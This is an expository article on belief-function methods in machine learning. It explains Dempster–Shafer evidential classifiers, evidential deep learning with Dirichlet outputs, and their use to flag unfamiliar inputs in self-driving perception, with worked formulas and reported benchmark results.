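# Belief functions in machine learning: evidential classifiers and evidential deep learning

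## Belief masses and Denœux's evidential classifiers

An evidential classifier assigns an input to one of several classes and also gives a number for how much evidence supports the assignment. Thierry Denœux, of the Université de technologie de Compiègne in France, began building such classifiers in the 1990s. He based them on Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that grew out of Arthur Dempster's work of 1967 and Glenn Shafer's book of 1976. The later evidential deep learning of Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) trains one network to output the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities and treats those parameters as evidence. Both approaches are most useful where a wrong guess has serious consequences. For example, a car's camera system will eventually encounter an object unlike anything in its training data, and a warning would then be more useful than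 a class label.

Most neural classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns one score per class into positive numbers that sum to one. Users read these numbers as probabilities. A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs can output the same 50/50 for a photograph with a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle, where there is strong evidence for both classes, and for a photograph of a circuit board, where there is no evidence for either.

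Researchers commonly distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and which more data cannot remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data should reduce. Epistemic uncertainty should be high for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one of a kind absent from the training data. Conflict and lack of evidence do not correspond exactly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For example, two features may support different classes only because the model has learned too little about how they go together, and more data would resolve that conflict.

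Any uncertainty score raises three separate questions. The first is whether it ranks inputs usefully, with mistakes and unfamiliar objects near the top. A score can do this very well even if its numerical value is meaningless. The second is whether the class probabilities are calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the inputs given an 80 per cent probability for a class belong to it. The third is whether the stated ignorance matches the information the model actually lacks.

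### Belief on sets of classes

Dempster–Shafer theory starts from a *frame* Ω, the set of possible answers to a question, which here are the class labels. A *mass function* m divides one unit of belief among the nonempty subsets of Ω. Mass on {cat, dog} supports "cat or dog" without favouring either. The mass on the whole frame, m(Ω), is the *ignorance mass*, the belief committed to no particular class. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which all the mass is on single classes.

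Two further quantities follow for any set of classes A:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A

Bel(A), the *belief* in A, is the total support for A. Pl(A), its *plausibility*, is one minus the support for its complement. Suppose the frame Ω is {cat, dog, horse}, with mass 0.5 on {cat}, 0.3 on {cat, dog} and 0.2 on Ω. Cat has belief 0.5 and plausibility 1, since no evidence excludes it. Dog and horse both have belief 0, with plausibilities 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing the plausibilities of the single classes by their sum gives a probability distribution, here about 0.59 for cat, 0.29 for dog and 0.12 for horse.

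*Dempster's rule* combines mass functions from independent items of evidence. It multiplies every mass in one by every mass in the other and gives each product to the intersection of the two sets. Where two sets have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict, κ. The rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − κ:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = [the sum of m₁(B)·m₂(C) over all B, C with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − κ)

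If one item of evidence puts 0.6 on {cat} and 0.4 on Ω, and a second puts 0.5 on each, their combination has 0.8 on {cat} and 0.2 on Ω. The agreement increases the mass on {cat}, and the ignorance masses multiply. If the second item puts its 0.5 on {dog} instead, the conflict is 0.3, and dividing by 0.7 gives 0.43 on {cat}, 0.29 on {dog} and 0.29 on Ω.

### Neighbours and prototypes as evidence

The k-nearest-neighbour rule classifies an input by a majority vote among the k most similar training examples. All k votes count equally, however far the examples are from the input. Earlier researchers had weighted the votes by distance, but Denœux (1995), in *A k-Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory*, objected that these weights were relative. They always ranged from 0 to 1 among the k neighbours, so very dissimilar examples could still decide the class. Denœux thought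 this a serious drawback where the training data might lack some classes, as in fault diagnosis or the recognition of military targets.

The evidential version treats each neighbour as evidence about the input's class and discounts it by its absolute distance d. In a typical form, given in the lecture *Classification and clustering* (Denœux, 2019), mass α·exp(−γd²) goes to the neighbour's class and the rest to Ω. Dempster's rule then combines the k mass functions. When every neighbour is far away, nearly all the mass stays on Ω. The 1995 method set its discount parameters by rule of thumb, and learning them from data improved the results further, as Denœux (2019) recalled in a paper on a later variant.

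Searching the training set for every new input is slow, so in 2000 Denœux replaced the neighbours with a small number of *prototypes*, reference points whose positions and class memberships are adjusted during training. *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning* (Tong, Xu and Denœux, 2021) sets out the computation in three steps.

1. For each prototype, the network measures the distance d from the input and computes a support s = α·exp(−(ηd)²). Here α, between 0 and 1, caps the prototype's influence, and η controls how fast that influence fades.
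2. The prototype has a degree of membership h in each class, and its memberships sum to 1. It puts mass h·s on each class and 1 − s on Ω.
3. Dempster's rule combines the mass functions of all the prototypes.

An example with two classes, each with one prototype that belongs wholly to it, shows what this adds to a softmax output. An input close to both prototypes gets s = 0.95 from each. The products are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for each class, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 for Ω, and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 for conflict. Dividing the class and Ω products by 1 − 0.9025 = 0.0975 gives the first row of the table. An input far from both prototypes gets s = 0.01 from each, which produces almost no conflict.

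| Input | s for each prototype | Mass on class 1 | Mass on class 2 | m(Ω) | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to both prototypes | 0.95 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.026 | 0.5 |
| Far from both prototypes | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.5 |

The probabilities agree, but the ignorance masses differ by a factor of nearly forty, and a decision rule can use this difference. In *Introduction to the evclass package* (2023), a guide to software for these classifiers, Denœux trained a network with six prototypes on the petal measurements of three kinds of iris, then added "unknown class" as a possible answer. The inputs given this answer lay in the outer region of the plot, far from every prototype.

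### A mass function inside ordinary networks

In *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Denœux (2018) later showed that classifiers with no apparent link to the theory perform the same kind of combination. He began with two-class logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and passes the sum through an S-shaped function to get a probability. The softmax layer of a deep network does the same for several classes, with the outputs of the last hidden layer as its features.

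The argument needs one new quantity. If an item of evidence supports a class to degree s and leaves 1 − s on Ω, its *weight of evidence* is w = −ln(1 − s). Because ignorance masses multiply when items agree, their weights add. Now let feature j, with value φⱼ, carry the weight

wⱼ = βⱼφⱼ + αⱼ

A positive wⱼ supports class 1 and a negative one supports class 2, in each case with strength |wⱼ|. Write w⁺ for the total weight behind class 1 and w⁻ for the total behind class 2. Dempster's rule makes the plausibility of class 1 proportional to exp(−w⁻) and that of class 2 proportional to exp(−w⁺). Normalising the two gives

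p(class 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w⁺ − w⁻)))

This is the logistic regression formula, where the αⱼ sum to the intercept β₀. With more than two classes, each feature supports a class or its complement, and the normalised plausibilities equal the softmax probabilities.

The class probability depends only on the difference w⁺ − w⁻, but the ignorance mass falls as either total grows. So a trained classifier seems to contain the missing information already, and a user would only need to extract it.

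The data determine the coefficients βⱼ and the sum of the αⱼ, but not the individual αⱼ, on which the masses depend. Consider a model with two features and an intercept of zero, and an input at which both features equal zero. If α₁ = α₂ = 0, neither feature carries any weight, and m(Ω) = 1. If α₁ = 3 and α₂ = −3, the features carry strong and opposite weights, and the masses are 0.487 on each class and 0.026 on Ω, the same as for the input close to both prototypes. Both choices give the same predicted probabilities for every possible input, so no amount of training data could favour one over the other. With several classes the βs are underdetermined too, since adding the same amount to a feature's coefficient for every class does not change the softmax output.

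Denœux resolved this with the *least-commitment principle*, which selects the least informative of the mass functions compatible with what is known. In practice, he chose the αⱼ that minimise the sum of squared weights of evidence over the training set. If each feature has mean zero, the solution splits the intercept equally among the features. The principle is reasonable, but Denœux used squares because they are easy to compute with. Another measure of information could give different ignorance masses, so m(Ω) is partly a convention.

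Even so, it can be useful. Denœux fitted logistic regression to data on 462 South African men, 160 of whom had had a heart attack, using only age and LDL cholesterol. The model treated ages above about 50 and LDL levels above about 6.9 as evidence for a heart attack, and lower values as evidence against. A man near both thresholds got a high ignorance mass and a young man with high LDL got a high degree of conflict, though the model gave both a probability near one half. Denœux then applied a cautious rule that names a class only if its belief is at least as great as the other's plausibility, and otherwise answers with both classes. The error rate fell from 31.4 to 12.0 per cent, but the rule left 42.2 per cent of cases undecided. A forced choice on those cases would have been wrong about 46 per cent of the time, so the rule withheld answers where the classifier did little better than chance.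 Denœux did not compare it with the simpler rule of withholding an answer whenever the probability is near one half.

The hidden mass function of logistic regression, though, assigns less ignorance to unfamiliar inputs, when it should assign more. Each weight wⱼ changes linearly with its feature, so its magnitude is small near some middle value and grows without limit on either side. An impossible patient aged 150 with an LDL of 60 would get an ignorance mass of almost zero, whereas the prototype network would assign a mass near 1. The same will happen in a deep network when a strange input drives the last-layer features to extreme values.

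The printed outputs in the evclass guide suggest that ignorance can also vanish on familiar data. For a logistic regression on 33 radar measurements, the ignorance mass m(Ω) was below 0.000004 in each of the five cases shown. One case had masses of 0.114 and 0.886 on the two classes, which imply total weights of about 13.5 and 15.6. These weights probably reflect overlapping measurements whose fitted coefficients largely cancel each other out, rather than overwhelming evidence for both classes. The cancellation doesn't affect the probability, which depends only on the difference between the weights, but it does distort the ignorance mass.

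### The deep version of 2021

Tong and colleagues combined the prototype classifier with a convolutional network, which learns visual features from raw pixels and turns the input into a feature vector. A Dempster–Shafer layer replaces the usual softmax. It computes the distances from that vector to learned prototypes and outputs one mass per class plus m(Ω). The last layer then assigns the input to a class or a set of classes. Training adjusts the features and prototypes together.

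The classifier chooses a set according to its utility. A correct single class scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A pair that contains the true class scores between 0.5 and 1, depending on the tolerance for imprecise answers that the user sets. At a tolerance of 0.5 the classifier always names one class, and at 1 it always answers Ω, which can never be wrong. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the share of set-valued answers rose from 0.5 per cent at a tolerance of 0.6 to 14 per cent at 0.8 and 23 per cent at 0.9. Many of the sets made sense. For example, the answer for a photograph of a cat that the network had labelled "dog" became {cat, dog} at 0.6. Others did not, such as {cat, deer, dog, horse} at 0.9 for a car labelled "airplane".

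When the classifier had to name a single class, its accuracy was close to that of a softmax network with the same feature extractor. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, Tong and colleagues report that the evidential classifier scored 89.78 per cent against the softmax network's 89.59 with one extractor, and 93.61 against 93.53 with another. With the strongest extractor, a vision transformer, the evidential classifier was slightly worse, at 99.08 against 99.21. These gaps amount to 19, 8 and 13 images, with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05. The evidential classifier gained more on two other tasks: 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points on recordings of city sounds, and 0.7 to 0.9 points on classifying the relation between two words in a sentence.

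To test novelty detection, Tong and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 classifiers two sets of unfamiliar images: CIFAR-100, which holds similar photographs in 100 other classes, and MNIST, which holds 70,000 handwritten digits. They removed images of classes that CIFAR-10 also contains. A good classifier should assign Ω often to the unfamiliar images and seldom to the familiar ones. At tolerances between 0.7 and 0.9, only the evidential networks did this, and their difference from the softmax networks had p < 0.001 on both sets. Below 0.7, neither kind worked well. The evidential networks also did better in tests of the sound classifier on spoken digits and in tests on new word relations.

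The comparison somewhat favours the evidential network. Under the softmax version of the utility rule, a pair of classes scores higher than the likelier class alone only if that class holds less than the tolerance, say 0.8, of their joint probability. A softmax network with inflated probabilities will therefore almost never choose a set, even if its probabilities rank familiar inputs above foreign ones quite well. Setting a separate threshold for each network, so that both reject the same share of familiar images, would have tested only how well each network ranks the inputs.

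Tong's 2022 thesis, *Evidential deep neural network in the framework of Dempster-Shafer theory*, extends the method to labelling every pixel of an image and also makes a matched comparison of this kind for errors on familiar images. With both networks rejecting 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test set, the evidential one rejected significantly more of the images it would have misclassified. It rejected 11.4 per cent of all horses and 1.1 per cent of all trucks. Cats, dogs, deer and horses, which look alike, made up 82 per cent of its rejections, so most of the rejections reflect ambiguity between known classes. To tell whether a rejected input was ambiguous or new, the user has to look at m(Ω) itself.

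### Repeated evidence and learned distance

Dempster's rule assumes that items of evidence are independent, but neighbours and prototypes need not be. Two training images may be consecutive frames of one video, for example. If a single prototype has α = 0.95 and η = 1, its ignorance mass reaches one half at a distance of 0.80. A hundred copies of that prototype at the same spot increase this distance to 2.22, although they add no information. Increasing k has a similar effect in the nearest-neighbour rule. The evclass guide first tries k = 5 on the radar data, then uses k = 8 because it gives the lowest error estimated on the training set. If all the neighbours agreed with a support of 0.5 each, this change would cut m(Ω) from 0.031 to 0.004.

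Training can offset some of this by shrinking the α of redundant prototypes, and the cost function in Denœux's 2019 lecture includes a penalty on large α. But the main term of that function rewards correct classification, which is compatible with many levels of ignorance. Denœux had also devised the cautious rule for combining evidence from overlapping sources, under which repeating an item changes nothing. The paper on logistic regression keeps Dempster's rule and leaves the cautious rule for later study. Assuming independence does little harm to the ranking of inputs as long as redundancy is spread evenly, but it does more harm to the interpretation of a value such as m(Ω) = 0.03 on its own.

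The other assumption is that less familiar inputs lie farther from the prototypes. The 2000 classifier computed distances from the input's own measurements to the prototypes, so an input with sufficiently extreme measurements always got an ignorance mass near 1. In the deep version, this guarantee applies to the feature vector instead, and the network learns its features from labelled examples of the known classes. The training loss has no term for keeping unknown objects apart from known ones. A network that has learned to tell dogs from cats, trucks and ships by fur, snout and ears may well place a wolf among the dog prototypes and so give it a small m(Ω).

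The novelty experiments are consistent with this worry. Tong and colleagues found that their classifiers rejected more of the handwritten digits than of the CIFAR-100 photographs, which they said was because digits look very different from anything in CIFAR-10. Distance in the learned space was thus better at detecting obviously different images than ordinary photographs of unknown animals or vehicles. A system used on the road would probably encounter the subtler kind of novelty more often.

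## Evidential deep learning: a network that outputs evidence

The prototype classifier derives its ignorance mass from distances. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, instead trained an ordinary network to output an amount of evidence for each class. Their method, evidential deep learning (EDL), needs only one pass through one network, so it takes less computation than the usual ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains several networks and combines their predictions, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, disabling a random part of it each time.

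### From evidence to a Dirichlet distribution

The output of EDL is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. For K classes it has K positive parameters, α₁ to α_K, and its density at the list (p₁, …, p_K) is proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) · p₂^(α₂ − 1) · … · p_K^(α_K − 1)

If S is the sum of the parameters, the average probability of class k is α_k/S. When every α equals 1, the density is flat and all lists are equally likely. The parameters (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give an average of one half, but (2, 2) spreads the density over almost all lists, while (200, 200) concentrates it on lists close to 50/50. The Dirichlet is a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over probability distributions. To learn from counts, statisticians start with the flat version and add 1 to α_k each time class k turns up.

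Audun Jøsang of the University of Oslo linked the Dirichlet to belief masses in *subjective logic*, a calculus of opinions. An opinion has a belief mass for each possible answer, an uncertainty mass u, and a base rate for each answer, which is its probability in the absence of evidence. In an example from Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2016), a proposition has belief 0.4, disbelief 0.2, u = 0.4 and base rate 0.9. Its expected probability is the belief plus the base rate times u, or 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. Each opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet, given the base rates and a *prior weight*, which determines how much evidence it takes to outweigh the base rates.

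Sensoy and colleagues gave every class the base rate 1/K and set the prior weight to K. If the network outputs evidence e_k ≥ 0 for class k, then

α_k = e_k + 1

S = α₁ + … + α_K

b_k = e_k/S

u = K/S

p_k = α_k/S = b_k + u/K

The beliefs b_k and the *vacuity* u sum to 1, and u serves as m(Ω). In the paper's example, a network with ten classes outputs evidence 40 for one class and none for the rest. The parameters are then (41, 1, …, 1) and S = 50, so the favoured class has belief 0.8 and u is 0.2. The expected probability is 0.82 for that class and 0.02 for each of the other nine.

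The network receives each input only once, and its output of 40 for the class is a value learned in training. The resulting Dirichlet is the same as if someone had started from a uniform Dirichlet and observed the class 40 times.

### What training minimises

A standard classifier needs little change. Sensoy and colleagues replaced its softmax layer with a ReLU, a function that turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and read the result as evidence. They considered three loss functions and chose the one based on squared error, because the other two produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results. With y_k = 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss for one training example is

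Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1) + λ · KL

The first sum is the squared error of the expected probabilities. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as total evidence grows. The last term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The method resets the α of the correct class to 1 before computing this term, so the penalty measures only how far evidence for the wrong classes moves the Dirichlet from the flat one.

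Suppose α = (9, 1, 1) and class 1 is correct. The expected probabilities are 0.818, 0.091 and 0.091, the error is 0.050 and the variance is 0.026. The penalty is 0 because no wrong class has any evidence. If class 2 is correct instead, the variance stays at 0.026, but the error rises to 1.504 and the penalty to 2.12.

Sensoy and colleagues added the penalty to shrink total evidence to zero for any example that the network cannot classify correctly. They raised its weight λ from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, or passes through the training data, because full strength from the start could push the network towards total uncertainty on examples that it would have learned to classify later. In *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) found that EDL reached an accuracy of 88.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the gradual increase and 75.0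 per cent with the weight fixed at 1.

### The experiments of 2018

Sensoy and colleagues used versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. They trained one on MNIST's digits and tested it on notMNIST, a set of images of letters. They trained a wider one on five classes of CIFAR-10 (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and tested it on the other five. On images from the classes used in training, EDL was about as accurate as the other methods. It got 99.3 per cent on MNIST, where every method scored between 99.1 and 99.5. On the five CIFAR classes it got 83 per cent, against 76 for a plain softmax network, 79 for a deep ensemble and 84 for dropout.

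On the unfamiliar images, EDL's predictions were much closer to maximum uncertainty than those of any other method. Sensoy and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the expected probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. This allowed a fair comparison with the other methods, which have no u. On familiar test images, they used u itself and had EDL withhold an answer when u was above a threshold. As they lowered the threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 100 per cent.

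They also attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, dropout kept the highest accuracy under attack but was confident even when wrong, whereas EDL became very uncertain about its wrong answers. However, the attacks were designed to change the classification, and an attacker who knew about u could also try to keep u low.

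### EDL and Dempster–Shafer classifiers

*Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023), a paper on medical images that uses Denœux's kind of network, warns readers not to confuse that method with EDL, which has a similar name. Both produce one mass per class and one for the whole frame. Denœux's framework also allows evidence for a set such as {cat, dog}, which standard EDL cannot represent. Subjective logic does allow belief in sets, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that uses this option, the hyper-evidential neural network.

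The two models also produce masses differently. A user can trace a prototype classifier's masses back to particular prototypes. A single EDL network outputs K numbers, which the formulas above convert into masses without using Dempster's rule.

A more serious difference for unfamiliar inputs is that nothing in EDL makes u large far from the training data. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so as an input moves farther away in a fixed direction, each class score eventually changes at a constant rate. If any score keeps rising, its evidence grows without limit and u falls towards zero. The hidden mass function of logistic regression has the same fault, and the deep prototype network avoids it only in its feature space.

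Gao and colleagues report that, in practice, standard EDL becomes less confident on difficult inputs near class boundaries but can stay confident on out-of-distribution inputs. One remedy, from *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), is to scale the evidence by the training set's size and by a separate estimate of how densely the training data cover the region around the input. Without the density estimate, this method detected out-of-distribution inputs hardly better than chance.

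### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

Vacuity depends only on total evidence, so strong evidence split evenly between classes gives a low u. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) therefore defines a separate measure of conflict, *dissonance*, which is high when several classes have large and similar beliefs. The table gives three cases, each with three classes. The first case comes from the survey by Gao and colleagues.

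| Evidence | Expected probabilities | Entropy (share of maximum) | Vacuity u | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 9, 9) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (27, 0, 0) | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0 |

Entropy does not distinguish the first case from the second, nor does vacuity distinguish it from the third. A system that should stop for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs therefore needs another measure besides u.

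The KL penalty complicates this, because it discourages the network from ever producing the first case. An image halfway between a cat and a dog has only one correct label in training, and the penalty treats any evidence for the other animal as a fault. If the penalty succeeds completely, all evidence goes to a single class, and the formulas give

highest probability = 1 − u · (K − 1)/K

In the ten-class example this is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. Under these conditions u is just the highest class probability on another scale, so it ranks inputs in the same order.

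Trained networks come close to this. Chen and colleagues tested how well several scores separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 is perfect. EDL scored 82.30 with the highest probability and 82.32 with u. The use of entropy in 2018 therefore probably made little difference to the ranking. EDL's class probabilities can also do much of what its u can do. Chen and colleagues' own variant, which has no KL penalty, scored 87.84 with the highest probability and 89.94 with u, so u did help there.

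### Training examples that teach nothing

EDL networks sometimes fail to learn even their training data. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, traced the failure to examples for which the network outputs no evidence. Training adjusts the network in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each of the network's raw scores. In EDL, one factor in this gradient is the slope of the function that turns scores into evidence. When that function is ReLU, the slope is zero at every negative score. If all scores for an example are negative, the gradient is zero and the correct label has no effect on training.

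Two common alternatives to ReLU reduce the problem but do not remove it. The exponential function has a slope equal to the evidence, so the slope approaches zero as the evidence does. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, behaves nearly the same when scores are very negative. At a score of −10, both slopes are about 0.00005. A softmax network trained in the standard way does not have this problem, and its gradient is largest when the correct class has a probability near zero.

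Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, show the fault on four MNIST images. A softmax network quickly learned all four. An EDL network with ReLU still classified only two correctly after 100 iterations and gave the other two zero evidence. On CIFAR-100, an EDL network with ReLU and the squared-error loss reached about 36 per cent accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below softmax.

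The KL penalty cannot fix this because it removes evidence for wrong classes without adding any for the correct one. A strong penalty even pushes more examples into the dead zone. Pandey and colleagues instead add a term that raises the raw score of the correct class whenever that score is negative. They weight the term by u, so it has full weight when there is no evidence and less as evidence grows. They also propose a new evidence function that is exponential for negative scores and linear for positive ones.

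Most of the improvement comes from replacing ReLU with the exponential. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 19.5 per cent with ReLU, 95.2 with the exponential and 95.4 with the exponential plus the new term. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 55.5, 75.8 and 76.0. The new term matters much more under a heavy KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 1 on CIFAR-100, EDL's accuracy fell to 34.3 per cent, while the repaired version's stayed at about 70 per cent.

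The same experiment gave a misleading result on calibration. The collapsed network had an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of only 1.6 per cent, because it gave nearly uniform probabilities to many images and was seldom right. The repair restored the accuracy but raised the calibration error to 26.4 per cent, because the network's answers were now right far more often than its probabilities implied.

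### Which parts of the recipe matter

Chen and colleagues argue that the 2018 recipe doesn't need the prior weight of K, the variance term or the KL penalty. They object to the prior weight because it makes the meaning of evidence depend on the number of classes. With 100 classes, evidence of 100 for one class and none for the others gives that class a probability of only about 0.5. To reach 0.9, a network needs evidence of 80 with ten classes and 8,990 with a thousand. They replace α = e + 1 with α = e + λ, where λ is now a constant tuned on validation data (0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST). They drop the variance term because it always rewards more evidence, which encourages overconfidence. They think the KL penalty suppresses too much of the evidence for wrong classes, since a badly written 3 does offer some evidence for an 8.

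Re-EDL, the version without any of the three parts, did best in tests that used u to pick out images from six other collections, including traffic signs, faces and food, with networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Mean score for detecting foreign images |
|---|---|
| EDL as of 2018 | 82.32 |
| Without the variance term | 82.36 |
| With a tuned λ | 83.75 |
| Without the KL penalty | 84.50 |
| Re-EDL, with all three changes | 85.46 |

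The scores varied by about a point between runs, so the variance term on its own made no measurable difference. Removing the penalty helped most. An ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 84.47 but took five times as much computation.

Chen and colleagues consider EDL's formula for turning scores into probabilities essential. Replacing only softmax with this formula raised the detection score by about four points under two different losses. Softmax probabilities stay the same when every score rises by the same amount, so they don't reflect the overall level of the scores. Adding λ makes the probabilities depend on that level, and softplus preserves differences in level that an exponential would exaggerate. Pandey and colleagues favour the exponential because it gives stronger gradients, but in Re-EDL it scored 82.39 at detecting foreign images, against 85.46 for softplus.

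Removing the KL penalty improves the ranking, and so the detection of unfamiliar objects, but it also brings u, the measure of ignorance, close to zero for those objects. With the penalty, EDL produced on average about 285 units of evidence for a CIFAR-10 test image and 29 for a foreign one. Without it, the averages were about 1,172 and 471. For foreign images, these averages correspond to a u of 0.26 with the penalty and 0.02 without it.

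On familiar inputs, the penalty can clearly help. In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise 30 spoken words and let them withhold uncertain answers until 99.9 per cent of the remaining ones were correct. With u as the score, an EDL network answered 81.6 per cent of all recordings correctly with the penalty and 47.1 per cent without it. This fits the formula above, because the penalty ties u to the highest probability, which predicts mistakes well. A plain softmax network scored by entropy beat both, at 88.4 per cent. Hayta and colleagues did not test unfamiliar inputs, so their result doesn't contradict the one on CIFAR-10. They agree with Chen and colleagues that the variance term matters little.

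The penalty also helped Chen and colleagues' networks cope with noisy images, and in Pandey and colleagues' experiments, u rose under adversarial attack only when the penalty was included. Other researchers have changed the output distribution instead. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the Dirichlet with a more general family that can have several peaks, and the method performed worse when either of the two added components was fixed rather than learned.

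Current software leaves these choices open. *probly* (2026), a library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, implements EDL with the exponential function, the squared-error loss and the KL penalty. The penalty's weight rises to 1.0 over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, but to only 0.01 over five epochs on the much larger ImageNet. Because the penalty changes how much evidence a network produces, a u of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in networks trained with these two settings.

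## Flagging unfamiliar inputs in safety-critical perception

Many perception systems for self-driving cars use semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. A segmentation network must pick one of its known classes even for an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress on the motorway. Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, instead tend to treat unknown objects as background and output nothing for them (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026, *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*).

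*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes two common responses when a monitor flags an unfamiliar input: calling a human operator and switching to a safe mode with reduced performance, such as driving slowly. A system that combines many sensor readings can also discard a flagged reading and wait for the next.

### From a score to an alarm

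The monitor compares each pixel's uncertainty score with a threshold and flags the pixels above it. Lowering the threshold catches more of the unknown object but also flags more of the ordinary scene. The detection rate is the share of unknown pixels that the monitor flags, the false-positive rate is the share of known pixels that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are unknown. Three measures summarise the trade-off:

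- *AUROC* is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random unknown pixel scores higher than a random known one, so guessing gets 0.5.
- *Average precision* (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate.
- *FPR95* is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95 per cent of the unknown pixels.

An example with invented numbers shows why a low false-positive rate can mislead. Suppose an image has 2,000,000 pixels, of which 2,000 belong to a box on the road, and the monitor has an FPR95 of 1 per cent. It flags 1,900 pixels of the box and 19,980 pixels elsewhere, so its precision is under 9 per cent. If the false positives form patches of about 200 pixels, the driver or planner gets about 100 false alarms from one image. The monitor's AUROC would still be at least 0.94. In *Out-of-Distribution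 Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) prefer average precision because unknown pixels are rare and AUROC falls little even when false positives far outnumber true ones.

For most road tests, researchers train models on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from European cities with 19 labelled classes, and then test them on images that contain other objects. The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark has an anomaly track with animals and odd vehicles, and an obstacle track with 388 obstacles of 31 kinds, some of them at night or in snow. Lost and Found contains small items that people placed on roads, and its cleaned version has 1,709 obstacles in seven categories. Fishyscapes has one part built from Lost and Found and another, Static, with objects pasted into street scenes.

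Many detectors also train on substitutes for unknown objects, typically animals and household items cut out of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. This practice, called *outlier exposure*, matters when comparing results because these detectors have already learned something about what foreign objects look like.

### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides the ground around a vehicle into cells and records whether each is free or occupied. An evidential grid gives each cell a mass on "free", a mass on "occupied", and a mass on the whole frame Ω = {free, occupied}, which represents ignorance. Under Dempster's rule, a reading with all its mass on Ω leaves the map unchanged. Conflict between the map and a new reading may mean that something has moved into the cell. For example, if the map holds 0.8 on "free" and a new reading puts 0.6 on "occupied", with the rest on Ω in both,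 the conflict is 0.48.

*Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein, 2019) uses EDL to fill such a grid from car radar, which is cheap and robust but gives sparse, noisy detections. The input is a 128 × 128-cell image of detections from four corner radars, with static detections in one layer and moving detections in another. For each cell, the network outputs evidence for "free" and for "occupied", which the EDL formulas turn into two beliefs and u. The training targets come from a much denser map, built by accumulating readings from a lidar (a laser scanner) over the drive.

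For cells the lidar never observed, ordinary EDL training could only use a 50/50 target. The network recognised these hidden areas so well that it produced large, equal amounts of evidence for both answers, which signals conflict rather than ignorance. Bauer and colleagues therefore added a loss term that pushes u towards 1 wherever the target is "unknown". The training used labelled examples of ignorance but no foreign objects as outliers, and "unknown" here means unobserved rather than unfamiliar.

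They tested on 4,775 images from their own drives. The table shows the percentages of cells in the sensor's view marked free, occupied and unknown. The hand-built model spreads each radar detection along its ray, and the softmax network treats "unknown" as a third class.

| Method | Cells that are free | Cells that are occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built radar model | 25 / 0 / 75 | 25 / 4 / 71 |
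| Softmax network | 76 / 16 / 8 | 17 / 71 / 12 |
| Evidential network | 64 / 3 / 33 | 8 / 20 / 72 |

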